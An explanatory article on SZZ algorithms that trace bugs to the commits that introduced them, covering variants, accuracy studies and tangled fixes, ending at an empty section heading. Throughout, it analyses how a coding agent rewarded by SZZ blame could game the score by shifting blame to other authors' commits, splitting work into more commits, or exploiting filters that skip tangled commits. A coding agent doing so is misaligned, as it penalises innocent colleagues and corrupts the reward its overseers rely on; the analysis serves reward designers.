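# How SZZ-style defect attribution can blame the wrong commit, and how a coding agent could exploit it

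## How does SZZ choose the commit to blame, and how could its answer become a penalty?

SZZ is a family of algorithms that try to identify which past change to a program caused a bug. They start from the change that fixed the bug, search the project's version history for the edits that last modified the lines the fix altered, and return those edits as the likely cause. SZZ is named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published the first version in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (2005).

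Software researchers use SZZ mainly to label changes that caused bugs. They need thousands of examples, and tracing that many bugs by hand would take too long. Some labels are wrong because a fix can alter lines unrelated to the bug, and because the last person to change a line may only have re-indented it. A large statistical study can still be useful with some wrong labels, but the errors matter more when a label has consequences for whoever wrote the change. Suppose a company trains a coding agent, an AI system that writes and submits software changes with little human help, and lowers its score whenever SZZ traces a bug to one of its changes. The agent can then influence its own score, because its changes become part of the history SZZ uses to assign blame.

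### Commits, diffs and blame

Programmers keep a project's source code in a version-control system, usually Git. A *commit* is a snapshot of the project's files, with an author, a date and a short message about what changed. Each commit points to the one before it, its *parent*, and the chain of parents is the project's history. A *diff* is a line-by-line comparison of two snapshots, so the diff between a commit and its parent shows what that commit changed. A diff records every change as deleted and added lines, so an edited line appears as a deletion and an addition. SZZ depends on this because it traces the deleted line.

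Take a small online shop. Ana, a programmer, makes commit A, which creates a function that works out what a customer pays. It has a line that writes the price to a log, and for the moment it returns the price unchanged. A coding agent then submits commit B, which rewrites the last line so that the function applies a discount:

`return price - price * discount`

That would be right if a 20% discount arrived as 0.20. Everywhere else in this shop discounts are whole percentages, so it arrives as 20, and an item priced at 100 costs 100 − 100 × 20 = −1900. Before anyone notices, Ben makes commit C, which adds a line that sets the currency. Then a customer complains, someone files a bug report, and commit F repairs the function by dividing by 100:

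`return price - price * discount / 100`

The item now costs 80.

Git's *blame* command shows which commit and which author last modified each line of a file. For the pricing file as it stood just before the repair, the output looks roughly like this:

```
A  Ana     def final_price(price, discount):
A  Ana         log("pricing", price)
C  Ben         currency = "EUR"
B  agent       return price - price * discount
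```

According to Git's manual page for blame, the output doesn't cover lines that have since been deleted or replaced. If you ran blame on F, it would print F beside the return line, because F introduced the current version. To find the commit that introduced the faulty version, you have to run blame on the line in F's parent, C.

Outside the code, a project's record also includes bug reports and pull requests. A *bug report* is an entry in a separate tracking system, with a number, a date and a description of what went wrong. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a *pull request* as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. Other people discuss and review the proposal, automated tests run on it, and a maintainer then merges or rejects it.

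How a maintainer merges a pull request affects which commits blame can return later. The simplest way is to keep the proposed commits as they are and join them to the main history with an extra merge commit. *PR-SZZ* (Bludau and Pretschner, 2022) describes two alternatives. The maintainer can rebase the commits, which rewrites them as new ones, or squash them into a single commit, which loses the record of the steps in between. Blame can only return commits in the final history, so if a project squashes a pull request of ten commits, SZZ can only name the combined commit.

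### The 2005 algorithm

Bug fixes are fairly easy to find because programmers tend to announce them in commit messages, but the changes that caused the bugs are harder to identify. *Automatic Identification of Bug-Introducing Changes*, the 2006 paper by Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues that gave SZZ its name, explains that a fix shows roughly where a bug was but not when it was introduced or by whom, and that the person who fixes a bug is often not the one who introduced it.

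Śliwerski and colleagues had proposed a way to get from the fix to the cause. They worked on the histories of Eclipse, a programming environment, and Mozilla, the browser project. Both projects used CVS, an older version-control system whose *annotate* command does the job that blame does in Git. Leaving out some detail, their procedure goes like this:

1. Find a *bug-fixing commit*. Its message usually cites a bug report or contains a word such as "fixed". In the shop this is F.
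2. Compare it with its parent, and note the lines that it deleted or changed. F changed one, the return line.
3. Run blame on the parent version for those lines. The commits that come back are the *candidates*. For the return line as it stood in C, blame gives B.
4. Drop any candidate made after the bug report, since a change cannot cause a failure that a user had already seen.
5. Return whatever is left as the *bug-inducing commits*. Here that is B alone.

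Identifying fixes takes care because many numbers in commit messages don't refer to bug reports. One Eclipse message read "Updated copyrights to 2004", and there was a bug report numbered 2004, but its status was "invalid". Śliwerski and colleagues therefore gave each possible link between a commit and a bug report two scores. The first went up if the message looked like a reference to a bug, for example because the word "bug" came before the number. The second went up if the report fitted the commit, for example because its status was "fixed" or because the commit's author was the person responsible for the bug. They found links for 47% of the fixed bugs in Eclipse and 55% in Mozilla, so SZZ had no fix to start from for the rest.

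Bludau and Pretschner later recovered some of these missing cases by following references in pull requests as well as in commit messages. On average across six open-source projects, this let them match a further 18% of bug reports to a fix. Other researchers skip the bug reports and search commit messages for keywords, which is quicker but includes more commits that don't fix bugs.

SZZ's date check does not automatically discard changes made after the bug was reported, which most summaries don't make clear. In the worked example from 2005, bug 42233 was reported on 3 April 2003, and its fix changes lines 20 and 40 of a file and deletes line 60. The annotate command traces line 20 to a revision John made on 12 February, line 40 to one Kate made on 23 May, and line 60 to one Mary made on 10 June. Only John's revision, which contains a division by zero, is old enough to have caused the bug.

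Śliwerski and colleagues call commits made after the bug was reported "suspects", and they discard only some of them. They keep a suspect that is itself a bug fix, because it may have been a *partial fix*, which repaired only part of the bug and left the rest to a later commit. They also keep a suspect if there is separate evidence that it caused some other bug. They discard the rest, the "hard suspects", because they have no real evidence against them.

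Later authors mostly simplify this to a cut-off at the date of the report, as Bludau and Pretschner do in their account of the algorithm. Often there is no report date to use. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) gathered 1,930 bug fixes from public projects but could link only 212 (11%) to a valid report, so they made the date check optional in their own versions of SZZ.

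In the shop example, the date check makes no difference. Ben's commit C would be off the list whatever the dates, because F didn't change the currency line.

### The assumption underneath

As Kim and colleagues spelled out, SZZ assumes that the lines a fix deleted or changed are the lines that contained the bug. It also assumes that whoever last changed such a line introduced the bug.

Both rules of thumb are reasonable. Programmers mostly repair code at the place where it is broken, and a person who rewrites a line has had a chance to get it right. But the procedure uses only text and dates. It never runs the program, so it cannot establish that the function returned a sensible price before B and a senseless one after.

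Which commit SZZ blames for the pricing bug depends on how the programmer fixes it. The agent's line expects a fraction, but the checkout page sends a percentage, so a fix could change either one. F changes the return line, and blame returns B. Another programmer might have changed the checkout page to send 0.20 instead. The customer would still pay 80, but the deleted line would be in the checkout page, and blame would return the commit that last changed that line. Or the programmer might have inserted `discount = discount / 100` above the return line. The customer would again pay 80, but SZZ would return no commit, because a fix that only adds lines leaves no deleted line to trace.

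A general limit of SZZ is that it returns no candidate commit when a fix only adds code. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested four SZZ tools, in nine configurations, on 279 small artificial histories in which the commit that introduced the bug was known. In 14 of these histories, the fix for an omission or deletion bug only added code, and no configuration returned a candidate for any of them.

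SZZ therefore identifies the last commit to touch the text that a particular fix replaced, which is not necessarily the commit that caused the bug. The two may well be the same most of the time, but when they differ, nothing in the list of commits shows it.

### The rule-based variants

Kim and colleagues began fixing these weaknesses in 2006 by filtering out *cosmetic changes*, which are edits to spacing, layout or comments that don't affect the program's behaviour. If F had also deleted a blank line, the 2005 algorithm would have returned the commit that added that line too. Later variants each add a filter or a rule for choosing among candidate commits. The versions are now distinguished by prefixes, and the original is called B-SZZ.

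| Variant | Builds on | What it filters or selects |
|---|---|---|
| B-SZZ (basic) | – | No filter apart from the date check; returns every candidate |
| AG-SZZ (annotation graph) | B-SZZ | Ignores cosmetic changes; follows each line more exactly from version to version |
| MA-SZZ (meta-change aware) | AG-SZZ | Also drops commits that only copy or merge branches, or alter file properties such as permissions |
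| RA-SZZ (refactoring aware) | MA-SZZ | Also ignores refactoring, as far as a detection tool recognises it; Java only |
| L-SZZ (largest) | AG-SZZ | Selects one candidate, the one with the most changed lines |
| R-SZZ (most recent) | AG-SZZ | Selects one candidate, the latest |

*Refactoring* means restructuring code, for example by renaming or moving it, with the aim of keeping its behaviour the same. The *annotation graph* in AG-SZZ links each line of a file to the line it came from in the previous version, even if the line has moved up or down. Kim and colleagues wanted it because annotate showed only which revision a line dated from, such as revision 3. They needed the line's position in that revision to identify the function that had contained it, since functions change their names. They also left out fixes that touched an unusually large number of files, because they thought such commits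 probably did more than fix a bug.

In the versions of SZZ that Rosa and colleagues built, the filters for cosmetic changes and refactoring apply to the lines of the fix before blame runs. The filter for branch and permission changes applies afterwards, to the commits that blame returns. From the remaining commits, L-SZZ picks the largest, because a bigger commit had more room for a mistake, and R-SZZ picks the latest, because it was the last to leave the line in its faulty state. Both picks are guesses about which commit is most likely at fault, made without analyzing the code.

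L-SZZ and R-SZZ were originally built on AG-SZZ, but the versions that Rosa and colleagues tested also ignore branch and permission changes, so two papers that report on "R-SZZ" may have run slightly different programs. The table also omits some variants, such as DJ-SZZ, which uses a comparison tool that parses Java syntax and can skip changes to import statements.

All six variants in the table run blame on the lines that the fix deleted or modified, so none of them can find a bug-inducing commit that never touched those lines. *AgenticSZZ* (2026), which proposes a newer method in which a language model searches the history, describes all the variants it uses for comparison this way and adds that they differ mainly in how they filter or rank the commits that blame returns. *AgentSZZ* (2026), which also uses a language model for the search, gives much the same account.

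All six SZZ variants return B for the pricing bug. F changes one line, the change is neither cosmetic nor a refactoring, and B is an ordinary commit, so every variant is left with B as its only candidate.

### What researchers use the labels for

SZZ is mainly used for *just-in-time defect prediction*, in which a model estimates how likely a commit is to contain a bug when a programmer submits it, so that reviewers can focus on the risky ones. *Identifying Root Cause of bugs by Capturing Changed Code Lines* (2025) divides the work into labelling past commits, extracting features from them and training the model. SZZ commonly supplies the labels, and according to *ReDef* (2025), most existing data sets for this kind of prediction depend on it. A model trained on such data learns to predict which commits SZZ would blame, so it predicts bugs only to the extent that SZZ is right.

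The other big use of SZZ is studying who introduces bugs, when and how. Śliwerski and colleagues ran the first such study. In Eclipse, changes that later needed a fix touched 7.5 files on average, compared with 2.6 for other changes. About 24% of bug fixes in Eclipse led to a further fix, compared with 8% of other changes. The paper is subtitled "(On Fridays.)" because Friday's changes were the most likely to need fixing in both projects studied. In Eclipse, Friday's rate was only a tenth of a percentage point higher than Thursday's, so that result deserves less weight than the subtitle suggests.

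Rosa and colleagues cite a literature review of 187 papers involving SZZ. This research covers both people and properties of code, such as the names of local variables. The possible applications listed in the 2005 paper include checking whether changes by a specific group of developers lead to more problems.

Coding agents are now one of those groups. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests by five agents with 2,275 by humans, all from popular Python projects. They found bug-fixing commits by keyword, ran the SZZ implementation in PyDriller, a widely used tool for analysing Git histories, and counted the pull requests that contained at least one bug-inducing commit. To check for changes over time, they divided each project's period of agent activity into quarters. Agents had a lower share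 of these pull requests than humans in every quarter, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last one, and even there it was too small to matter in practice.

That comparison includes only bugs fixed by November 2025, when data collection ended, a year after the release of the oldest of the five agents. SZZ cannot count a bug until somebody has fixed it, so bugs that were still hidden by then are missing for both agents and humans. If agents' bugs and humans' bugs tend to stay hidden for different lengths of time, the result is biased, but the figures don't show in which direction.

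Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, applied a coarser relative of SZZ to more than 60 million bug fixes. For each fix by a human, they found the previous commit to the same file, regardless of which lines it changed, and checked whether an agent had written it. They then divided the agent's share of these preceding commits by its share of all commits in the project. A ratio of 1 would mean that the agent's commits precede fixes as often as its share of all commits predicts. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. Taken at face value, they suggest that these agents' commits are less likely than average to introduce bugs.

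Khosravani and Mockus checked the shortcut against line-level blame on 357 cases, and the two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether an agent or a human had introduced the bug. But line-level blame pointed to an agent in only 1.1% of those cases, so labeling every case "human" would have matched it about as often. The ratio also counts only fixes made by humans, so it leaves out bugs that an agent introduces and then fixes itself.

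Both studies compare averages, with no consequences for the agents. Such a comparison can still hold with many wrong labels, as long as the errors fall about equally on both groups. But when single commits are scored, each error counts against one particular author.

### From a label to a penalty

Developers train many AI systems with *reinforcement learning*. The system tries something and receives a number, the *reward*, and training makes actions with higher rewards more likely. For a coding agent, an obvious basis for the reward is whether its change passes the tests and gets merged.

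Tests and review could both have missed the bug in commit B. A test that called the pricing function with a discount of 0.20 would have passed, and a reviewer might well have found nothing wrong with the line, since the formula is correct for fractions. The bug appeared only later, when a real discount of 20 reached the function. A developer who wants the reward to reflect such bugs needs a way to trace a later fix back to the commit responsible. SZZ does that automatically for any project with a Git history.

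Here is about the simplest rule one could write. It is invented for illustration and does not come from any company's practice:

reward = 1 − 2 × (share of the blame for a later fix)

The 1 is for getting the commit merged. If SZZ returns a single candidate for the fix, that commit's share of the blame is 1. If SZZ returns several, they split the blame equally, so each of two candidates has a share of one half. A commit that SZZ never returns has a share of 0 and keeps its full point. The factor of 2 makes a merged commit with all the blame for a bug score worse than no commit, which scores 0.

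For the pricing bug, SZZ returns only B, so B's share is 1 and the agent scores 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. If the shop scored Ana and Ben the same way, A and C would each earn 1.

The rule's designer would want this outcome. The rule penalizes the agent, which wrote the faulty line, and doesn't blame the two people who did nothing wrong. If every case were like this one, training on the rule would push the agent towards checking what units a discount is in.

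The agent gets the point for merging at once, but the penalty comes only after somebody notices the bug, reports it and repairs it, which may take months or never happen. A commit that gets half the blame breaks even, so the agent would have scored 0 for the same line if SZZ had returned one innocent commit alongside B, and 0.5 if it had returned three. The customer's bill would have been −1900 in either case.

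The score depends only on whether the commit is merged and what SZZ returns, not on whether customers pay the right price. SZZ's result depends on which lines the fix replaces and who last changed them, and an agent that works in the repository every day has some influence over both. B would have scored 1 if the agent had divided by 100 in the first place, or if the line had been just as wrong but SZZ had put all the blame on Ana or Ben. *Blame shifting* occurs when an agent's choices move responsibility for a bug to another commit or author without making the bug any less likely, and under this rule it can earn the same score as writing the line correctly.

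## How often is SZZ wrong when nobody is trying to mislead it?

To measure how often SZZ is wrong, you need a set of bug fixes whose bug-inducing commits are already known. Researchers call such a set an *oracle*. Good oracles are rare because a project's own developers are best placed to say what caused a bug, and nobody can interview them about thousands of old bugs. Śliwerski and colleagues didn't test the accuracy of their 2005 algorithm. According to Rosa and colleagues, the researchers behind most of the later variants judged the results themselves, on sets of 25 to 365 fixes from projects they had not developed.

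### Oracles from developers' own words

Rosa and colleagues looked for fixes whose messages identified the commit at fault, as in "fixes a search bug introduced by 2508e12". Here, "2508e12" is the start of the commit's *hash*, its identifier in Git. They took 19.6 million GitHub commits from March 2011 to April 2020 and kept those whose messages contained both a word for fixing and a word for a bug. They then analysed the grammar of each sentence to check that the hash belonged to the bug and not to a feature the message also mentioned. That left 3,585 commits. Two people read each one, and both accepted 1,930. Most SZZ variants have to recognise comments in the code, so the test used only the 1,115 fixes in eight common programming languages.

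This sample is tiny and selective, about one commit in 10,000. Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that bugs whose cause a developer writes down may differ from other bugs. Some of these developers presumably found the commit that introduced the bug by running blame themselves, which would make SZZ look more accurate than it is.

*Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) uses a much bigger dataset of 76,046 tagged bug fixes from the Linux kernel, collected up to November 2022. Since October 2013, kernel developers have marked bug fixes with a line that starts with "Fixes:" and gives the hash of the commit that caused the bug. Reviewers see this line along with the rest of the commit. Because the tag is standard practice, the dataset includes many routine fixes, although they all come from one project written in C.

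The tags are not perfect either. Three annotators checked 383 randomly chosen tags and judged that 81% clearly pointed to the cause of the bug. In 26 cases they didn't know the kernel well enough to tell. Of the rest, 15 pointed to the commit that had created a function, though that commit hadn't directly caused the bug, and 11 involved an earlier, incomplete fix.

### The scores

*Precision* is the share of the commits SZZ flags that are bug-inducing, and *recall* is the share of all bug-inducing commits that it flags. If SZZ had returned both A and B for the pricing bug, which only B induced, its precision would have been one half and its recall 1. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high. When authors are penalized based on SZZ's output, low precision means that some are penalized for bugs they didn't introduce, and low recall means that some who did introduce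 bugs are missed.

On the 1,115 GitHub fixes, B-SZZ had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.69. About six in ten of the commits it flagged had not introduced the bug, and it missed about three in ten of the commits that had. On the kernel fixes, Lyu and colleagues measured slightly higher precision (0.42) but lower recall (0.58).

Two papers, both mainly about newer methods that use language models, re-ran the old rules for comparison. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) used 100 kernel fixes from September 2025 to January 2026. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) used 79 Java fixes from Rosa and colleagues' oracle. The table gives precision, then recall.

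| Variant | GitHub, eight languages (1,115 fixes) | Linux kernel, 2013–2022 (76,046 fixes) | Linux kernel, 2025–2026 (100 fixes) | GitHub, Java only (79 fixes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-SZZ | 0.39 / 0.69 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.59 | 0.28 / 0.66 |
| AG-SZZ | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.59 |
| MA-SZZ | 0.36 / 0.64 | 0.40 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.58 | 0.24 / 0.57 |
| RA-SZZ | 0.35 / 0.45 (80 Java fixes) | – | 0.51 / 0.58 | 0.25 / 0.49 |
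| L-SZZ | 0.52 / 0.45 | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.42 |
| R-SZZ | 0.66 / 0.57 | 0.59 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.47 |

The filters help less than you might expect. MA-SZZ, which ignores more kinds of commit than B-SZZ, has lower precision in all four columns. Rosa and colleagues were surprised by the low precision of RA-SZZ, given how much work it does to recognise refactoring, although they had only 80 Java fixes to test it on. (On the kernel it scores the same as MA-SZZ because its refactoring filter works only on Java.)

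Naming only one commit, as L-SZZ and R-SZZ do, raises precision in three of the columns. R-SZZ does best overall on both of the larger sets, but it is still a poor basis for punishing anyone. About 41 of every 100 kernel commits that R-SZZ blamed were not the ones the developers had named, and each would have scored −1 under the simple reward rule for the shop. More than half of the commits that did introduce bugs would have kept their full point.

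The date check raised R-SZZ's precision slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67, on the 129 GitHub fixes that had a real bug report. Rosa and colleagues also report a rise from 0.66 to 0.73 on all 1,115 fixes, but most of those had no report. For these, they assumed a report date one minute after the last bug-introducing commit. That is the best case for the check, and it requires already knowing which commits introduced the bug.

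Risse and Böhme also ran the basic algorithm on 75 fixes from the Java part of the same oracle. Their precision was 0.48, while Kondo and colleagues got 0.28 with almost the same recall. Much of the gap probably comes from how they calculated precision. Kondo and colleagues pooled the commits that B-SZZ named for all 79 fixes, and 52 of the 186 were right. Risse and Böhme calculated precision for each fix and averaged the results, so a fix with twenty candidates counts no more than a fix with one. Rosa and colleagues found an extreme case of the pooling problem in SZZ Unleashed, another public implementation. It named 72 commits for just three fixes, and only three of those commits were right. The tool's overall precision was 0.09.

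For the shop's reward rule, precision averaged per fix is more useful than the pooled figure. The candidates for a fix split the blame equally, so the precision for that fix equals the share of blame that goes to commits that introduced the bug. B-SZZ's average of 0.54 on the recent kernel fixes means that a little over half of the blame would go to the commits that the developers say introduced the bugs. The rest would go to other commits, or to none where SZZ returned nothing. The pooled figure measures how likely a commit is to have introduced a bug if SZZ names it.

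Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh used PyDriller in their comparison of agents' and humans' pull requests. PyDriller's version of SZZ had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67 on the GitHub fixes, and 0.43 and 0.55 on the kernel. Many of the labels behind their comparison are therefore likely to be wrong, for agents and humans alike.

Combining the results of several variants would not help much, because they mostly find and miss the same commits. In Rosa and colleagues' test, SZZ Unleashed was the only implementation to find bug-introducing commits that all the others missed, and it found 20. All the variants failed on the same 311 of the 1,115 fixes.

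### Fixes that only add lines

Rosa and colleagues read those 311 fixes to see what had gone wrong. The fix often left the faulty line unchanged and, for example, inserted a missing check above it.

Fixes that only add lines give git blame nothing to trace, and they made up 17.5% of the kernel fixes. Lyu and colleagues found a lower share, 8.9%, among the fixes in Rosa and colleagues' oracle whose repositories were still online, and they cite an earlier study of Apache projects that found a median of 7.6%, so the rate depends on the project. Leaving these fixes out of the kernel test raised B-SZZ's recall from 0.58 to 0.70, so they account for a large part of what it misses.

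Counting only the fixes that purely add lines understates the problem, because a fix can delete a line or two even when the added lines are what correct the bug. In the project *snake*, a developer lost an "else" branch while simplifying a chain of conditions. The fix restored the branch and also deleted two lines unrelated to the bug, so tracing the deleted lines leads to the wrong commit.

SZZ also misses bug-inducing commits that only delete lines. One kernel commit removed a call that set up part of a sound driver, and because the commit added no lines, blame can never return it. Delete-only commits made up 0.7% of the bug-inducing commits in the kernel, but 9.5% of those in Rosa and colleagues' oracle.

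### Bugs caused in another file

Lyu and colleagues sorted the kernel fixes by how B-SZZ had fared on them. It found every guilty commit for 57.7% of the fixes and some of the guilty commits for another 1.3%. Fixes that only added lines took up 17.5%, and in 0.5% the guilty commits had only deleted lines. That leaves 23.1% in which the fix did change or delete something, but blame led to the wrong commit. In these cases the guilty commit had changed:

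- a file that the fix didn't touch (7.2% of all fixes)
- other lines in the same function (6.6%)
- another part of the same file (5.2%)
- the same line, but further back in its history (4.1%)

The first group is the hardest to address. In one kernel example, a commit changed a constant shared by several files, each of which then had to convert units. The commit missed one file, and the fix later added the conversion there. The repaired file's history contains no link to the commit that changed the constant.

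The shop's bug could have started the same way. If the checkout page had sent fractions at first, the agent's line in B would have been correct when it was committed. A later commit could then have switched the page to whole percentages without updating the pricing function. Commit F would make the same repair to the return line, and blame would still return B instead of the later commit.

Over 13% of the kernel's bug-inducing commits share no file with the fix. This is higher than the 7.2% above because it is a share of bug-inducing commits, not of fixes, and includes fixes that only add lines. Across four samples, Risse and Böhme found no shared file in 5.5% of kernel fixes, about 10% of fixes in both the C/C++ and the Java projects from GitHub, and 13.2% of fixes in Apache projects. No rule-based variant had an F1 above 0.10 on these cases, and all of them scored zero on the kernel and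 Java cases.

When SZZ is used to assign penalties, blaming the wrong commit is worse than blaming none. If a fix only adds lines, SZZ finds no commit to blame, so whoever introduced the bug keeps their point, but nobody else loses anything. If the bug came from another file, SZZ will usually blame someone who didn't cause it. In the changed version of the shop story, the agent scores −1 for a line that was correct when it wrote it, and whoever changed the checkout page scores 1.

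### Artificial histories with known answers

When an SZZ tool fails on a real bug, the cause is often unclear because the same history may include a fix that adds lines, a moved file and a merge. Higo and colleagues built SZZBench to separate these possible causes. A text file for each of its 279 scenarios lists a series of commits, what each one changes, and where the bug enters and leaves. A program builds a Git repository from the list. The SZZ tool receives the repository and the hash of the fix, and in 267 scenarios it passes only if it returns exactly the right commits.

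They also scored 26 naive rules on the same scenarios. One always selects the commit just before the fix, and another selects every commit by a particular author. The most successful rule always selects the second commit, regardless of the code or the fix. It passes 160 scenarios, compared with 161 for PyDriller.

PyDriller and the naive rule pass only 97 scenarios in common. PyDriller solves 64 that the naive rule gets wrong, and the naive rule solves 63 that PyDriller gets wrong, so their similar scores don't mean that PyDriller is no better than guessing. The naive rule does so well because the second commit is the right answer in many of these short histories, which is a result of how people write test cases. Someone who saw only "161 out of 279" wouldn't know that a rule with no knowledge of the code could match it. For someone choosing an SZZ tool to score an agent, the useful information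 is which scenarios it fails.

PyDriller passes only one of the 46 scenarios that none of the naive rules can pass, all of which have two or three guilty commits. A setting can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. SZZ Unleashed passes 156 scenarios if it traces each line back one step, but only 28 at its default of three steps. In the scenarios it passes at one step but fails at three, the default setting makes it blame some innocent commits along with all the guilty ones.

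PyDriller's precision on SZZBench is 0.78, about twice its precision on real projects. Higo and colleagues warn against reading such figures as estimates of accuracy in practice, because the benchmark's scenarios don't occur in the same proportions as real bugs.

### Is there always a guilty commit?

All of these scores assume that every bug has a commit that introduced it. In *How Bugs Are Born*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues asked when that is true. They imagine a *perfect test*, which could run on any past version of the program and would fail only if the bug was present, judged by what the program was supposed to do at the time. They would run it on the version just before the fix, then on each earlier version in turn. The bug first shows in the earliest version in the unbroken series of failures. If the code in that version's commit made the test fail, the commit introduced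 the bug.

Sometimes no commit introduced the bug. The code that ElasticSearch, a search engine, used to download plug-ins from GitHub worked for about seven months, then broke when GitHub changed its interface. The lines that the fix replaced had been correct when written. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues call this an *extrinsic* bug, because its cause lies outside the project's recorded history. SZZ cannot mark a bug as extrinsic, so it would blame whoever wrote the replaced lines.

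Nobody can build the perfect test for every bug, because old versions often won't run and old requirements are hard to recover. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues worked out by hand what the test would show for 116 bugs in ElasticSearch and Nova, a part of the OpenStack cloud software. Four SZZ-based algorithms had F1 scores between 0.44 and 0.77 when measured against those results.

Developers who label bugs also have difficulty identifying the right commit. Kondo and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, three times on each of the 79 Java fixes. It was more accurate than the rule-based variants, but in 22 cases at least one run disagreed with the developer's label. Two of the researchers reviewed the code and history of all 22 and decided that Claude Code was wrong in 6 and the label was wrong in 7. In one of those 7, the fix repaired Android code, but the label pointed to a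 commit that affected only iOS. The right commit was its parent, so the developer had probably copied the wrong hash.

The other 9 cases were ambiguous. Two depended on whether a slowdown or a warning from a code checker counts as a bug. In two more, the same change existed on two branches under different hashes. In another, the fix repaired two bugs but the label covered only one. The last four are discussed below.

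Bad labels could explain only part of SZZ's low scores. R-SZZ found 37 of the 79 labelled commits. Even on the very generous assumption that it had the better answer in all 16 cases with a wrong or ambiguous label, it would still have missed 26 commits, a third of the total. The labels could be worse than this suggests, because Kondo and colleagues searched for alternative culprits only where Claude Code had given a different answer.

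In the remaining four ambiguous cases, one commit introduced a fault that did no harm at first, and a later commit triggered it by changing how the program used that code. Kondo and colleagues confirmed this with tests that, given the same input, passed before the later commit, failed after it, and passed again after the fix. In most of these cases, Claude Code named one of the two commits and the developer named the other, and neither choice is obviously wrong.

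Suppose B contained its faulty line from the start, but the shop offered no discounts until a colleague's commit D switched on a summer sale. A test that buys something at the checkout passes before D and fails from D onwards, which suggests that D is to blame. A test that calls the pricing function directly with a discount of 20 fails from B onwards. Both tests are reasonable, so even with a perfect test, the answer depends on what somebody chooses to run. SZZBench avoids the choice by requiring every commit that was necessary for the failure, which here means both B and D.

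SZZ would return only B, so the agent would score −1 under the shop's reward rule. For the same faulty line, the agent would score 0 if the rule split the blame between the commit that introduced the fault and the commit that triggered it, and 1 if the rule blamed only the commit that triggered it.

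## What happens when a bug fix also contains unrelated changes?

In the pricing example so far, commit F only repairs one line. Programmers often tidy a nearby line, add a small feature or fix another bug in the same commit as a bug fix. A commit that mixes changes made for different purposes is called a *tangled commit*. Each unrelated line that a tangled fix deletes or rewrites can add a candidate bug-introducing commit.

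Suppose the person who repairs the discount also wants the log to record it, and wants the currency to come from the shop's settings. F now rewrites three lines:

```
-    log("pricing", price)
-    currency = "EUR"
-    return price - price * discount
+    log("pricing", price, discount)
+    currency = settings.currency
+    return price - price * discount / 100
```

Blame traces the deleted lines to commits A, C and B, in that order, and the usual filters remove none of them. The logging and currency edits change what the program does, so they don't count as cosmetic changes or refactoring. All three commits also pass the date check, because they are older than the customer's complaint.

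### One bug under four scoring rules

The shop's reward rule, 1 − 2 × (share of the blame), splits the blame equally among the candidates. A designer could also assign full blame to every candidate, or use R-SZZ or L-SZZ to pick one. With the clean fix, B is the only candidate, so it scores −1 while A and C score 1 under any of these methods, but the choice of method matters a lot with the tangled fix.

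| How the rule assigns blame | A (Ana) | B (agent) | C (Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits it equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Charges every candidate in full | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Charges the latest candidate | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Charges the largest candidate | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the equal split, a commit that is one of *k* candidates scores 1 − 2/*k*. B's score therefore rises from −1 to 1/3 because the fix also edits two harmless lines, while Ana and Ben each lose 2/3 of a point. The three scores add up to 1 with either fix, so the extra edits change who is penalized but not the total penalty.

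Giving every blamed commit the full penalty makes that route ineffective, because B scores −1 no matter how many other commits are blamed. But Ana and Ben now also score −1, for lines that had nothing to do with the bug. The agent would be penalized in the same way whenever someone else's tangled fix touched one of its own harmless lines.

The rules that pick one candidate give it all the blame and the others none. Under the "latest" rule, B is not blamed because Ben's commit came after it. If F had rewritten Ana's logging line but left Ben's currency line alone, B would have been the latest candidate and would have scored −1. Under the "largest" rule, B is not blamed because F's change to Ana's line makes A a candidate, and A created the whole function while B changed only one line of it.

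Compared with a clean fix, a tangled fix never worsens the score of B, the commit that introduced the bug. It improves the score under some rules but not others, and sometimes only if the fix also changes a line from a particular neighbouring commit.

SZZ goes wrong here because it treats every replaced line as equally good evidence about the bug. The unrelated changes are easy to spot, because F's diff stays in the history and the bug report mentions neither logging nor currency. Anyone can rerun blame on the return line alone and get B. The diff doesn't show why somebody mixed the changes, though. How much an agent could gain from mixing them depends partly on how often it fixes bugs in its own code.

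### When the faulty commit is the tangled one

The commit that introduced the bug can also contain unrelated changes. Suppose the agent's commit B contained the faulty discount, a new function for shipping costs and a corrected label on the checkout page. If the fix changes only the discount code, SZZ still correctly attributes the bug to B. But SZZ labels whole commits, so the agent scores −1 for all of B, including the shipping function and the label.

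If the agent had submitted the same work as three commits, only the discount commit would have scored −1, and the total would have been 1. Without the bug, the totals would have been 1 for a single commit and 3 for three. The agent could therefore raise its score by splitting its work into more commits, without writing better code, because the reward rule scores each commit. Scoring each completed task instead would remove this incentive.

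If the shipping function were thirty lines long, B would be bigger than A, so the "largest" rule would blame B even after the tangled fix. That would be the correct result, but B's size has nothing to do with the discount. The same rule would blame Ana if she had added thirty harmless lines.

Herzig and Zeller, in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013), point out that discarding tangled commits works only if a program can recognise them and they are rare enough that the remaining data are still usable. They prefer to separate the changes within each commit.

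If a reward rule ignores F because it is tangled, SZZ has no fix to start from, and B keeps its full point instead of the 1/3 it gets under the equal split. A filter that ignores tangled bug-inducing commits would be even worse, because an agent always decides what goes into its own commits. Discarding a commit leaves a research data set with a missing data point, but here it produces a perfect score. A designer who wants such a filter should leave the commit unscored until somebody has checked it.

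### How common tangled fixes are

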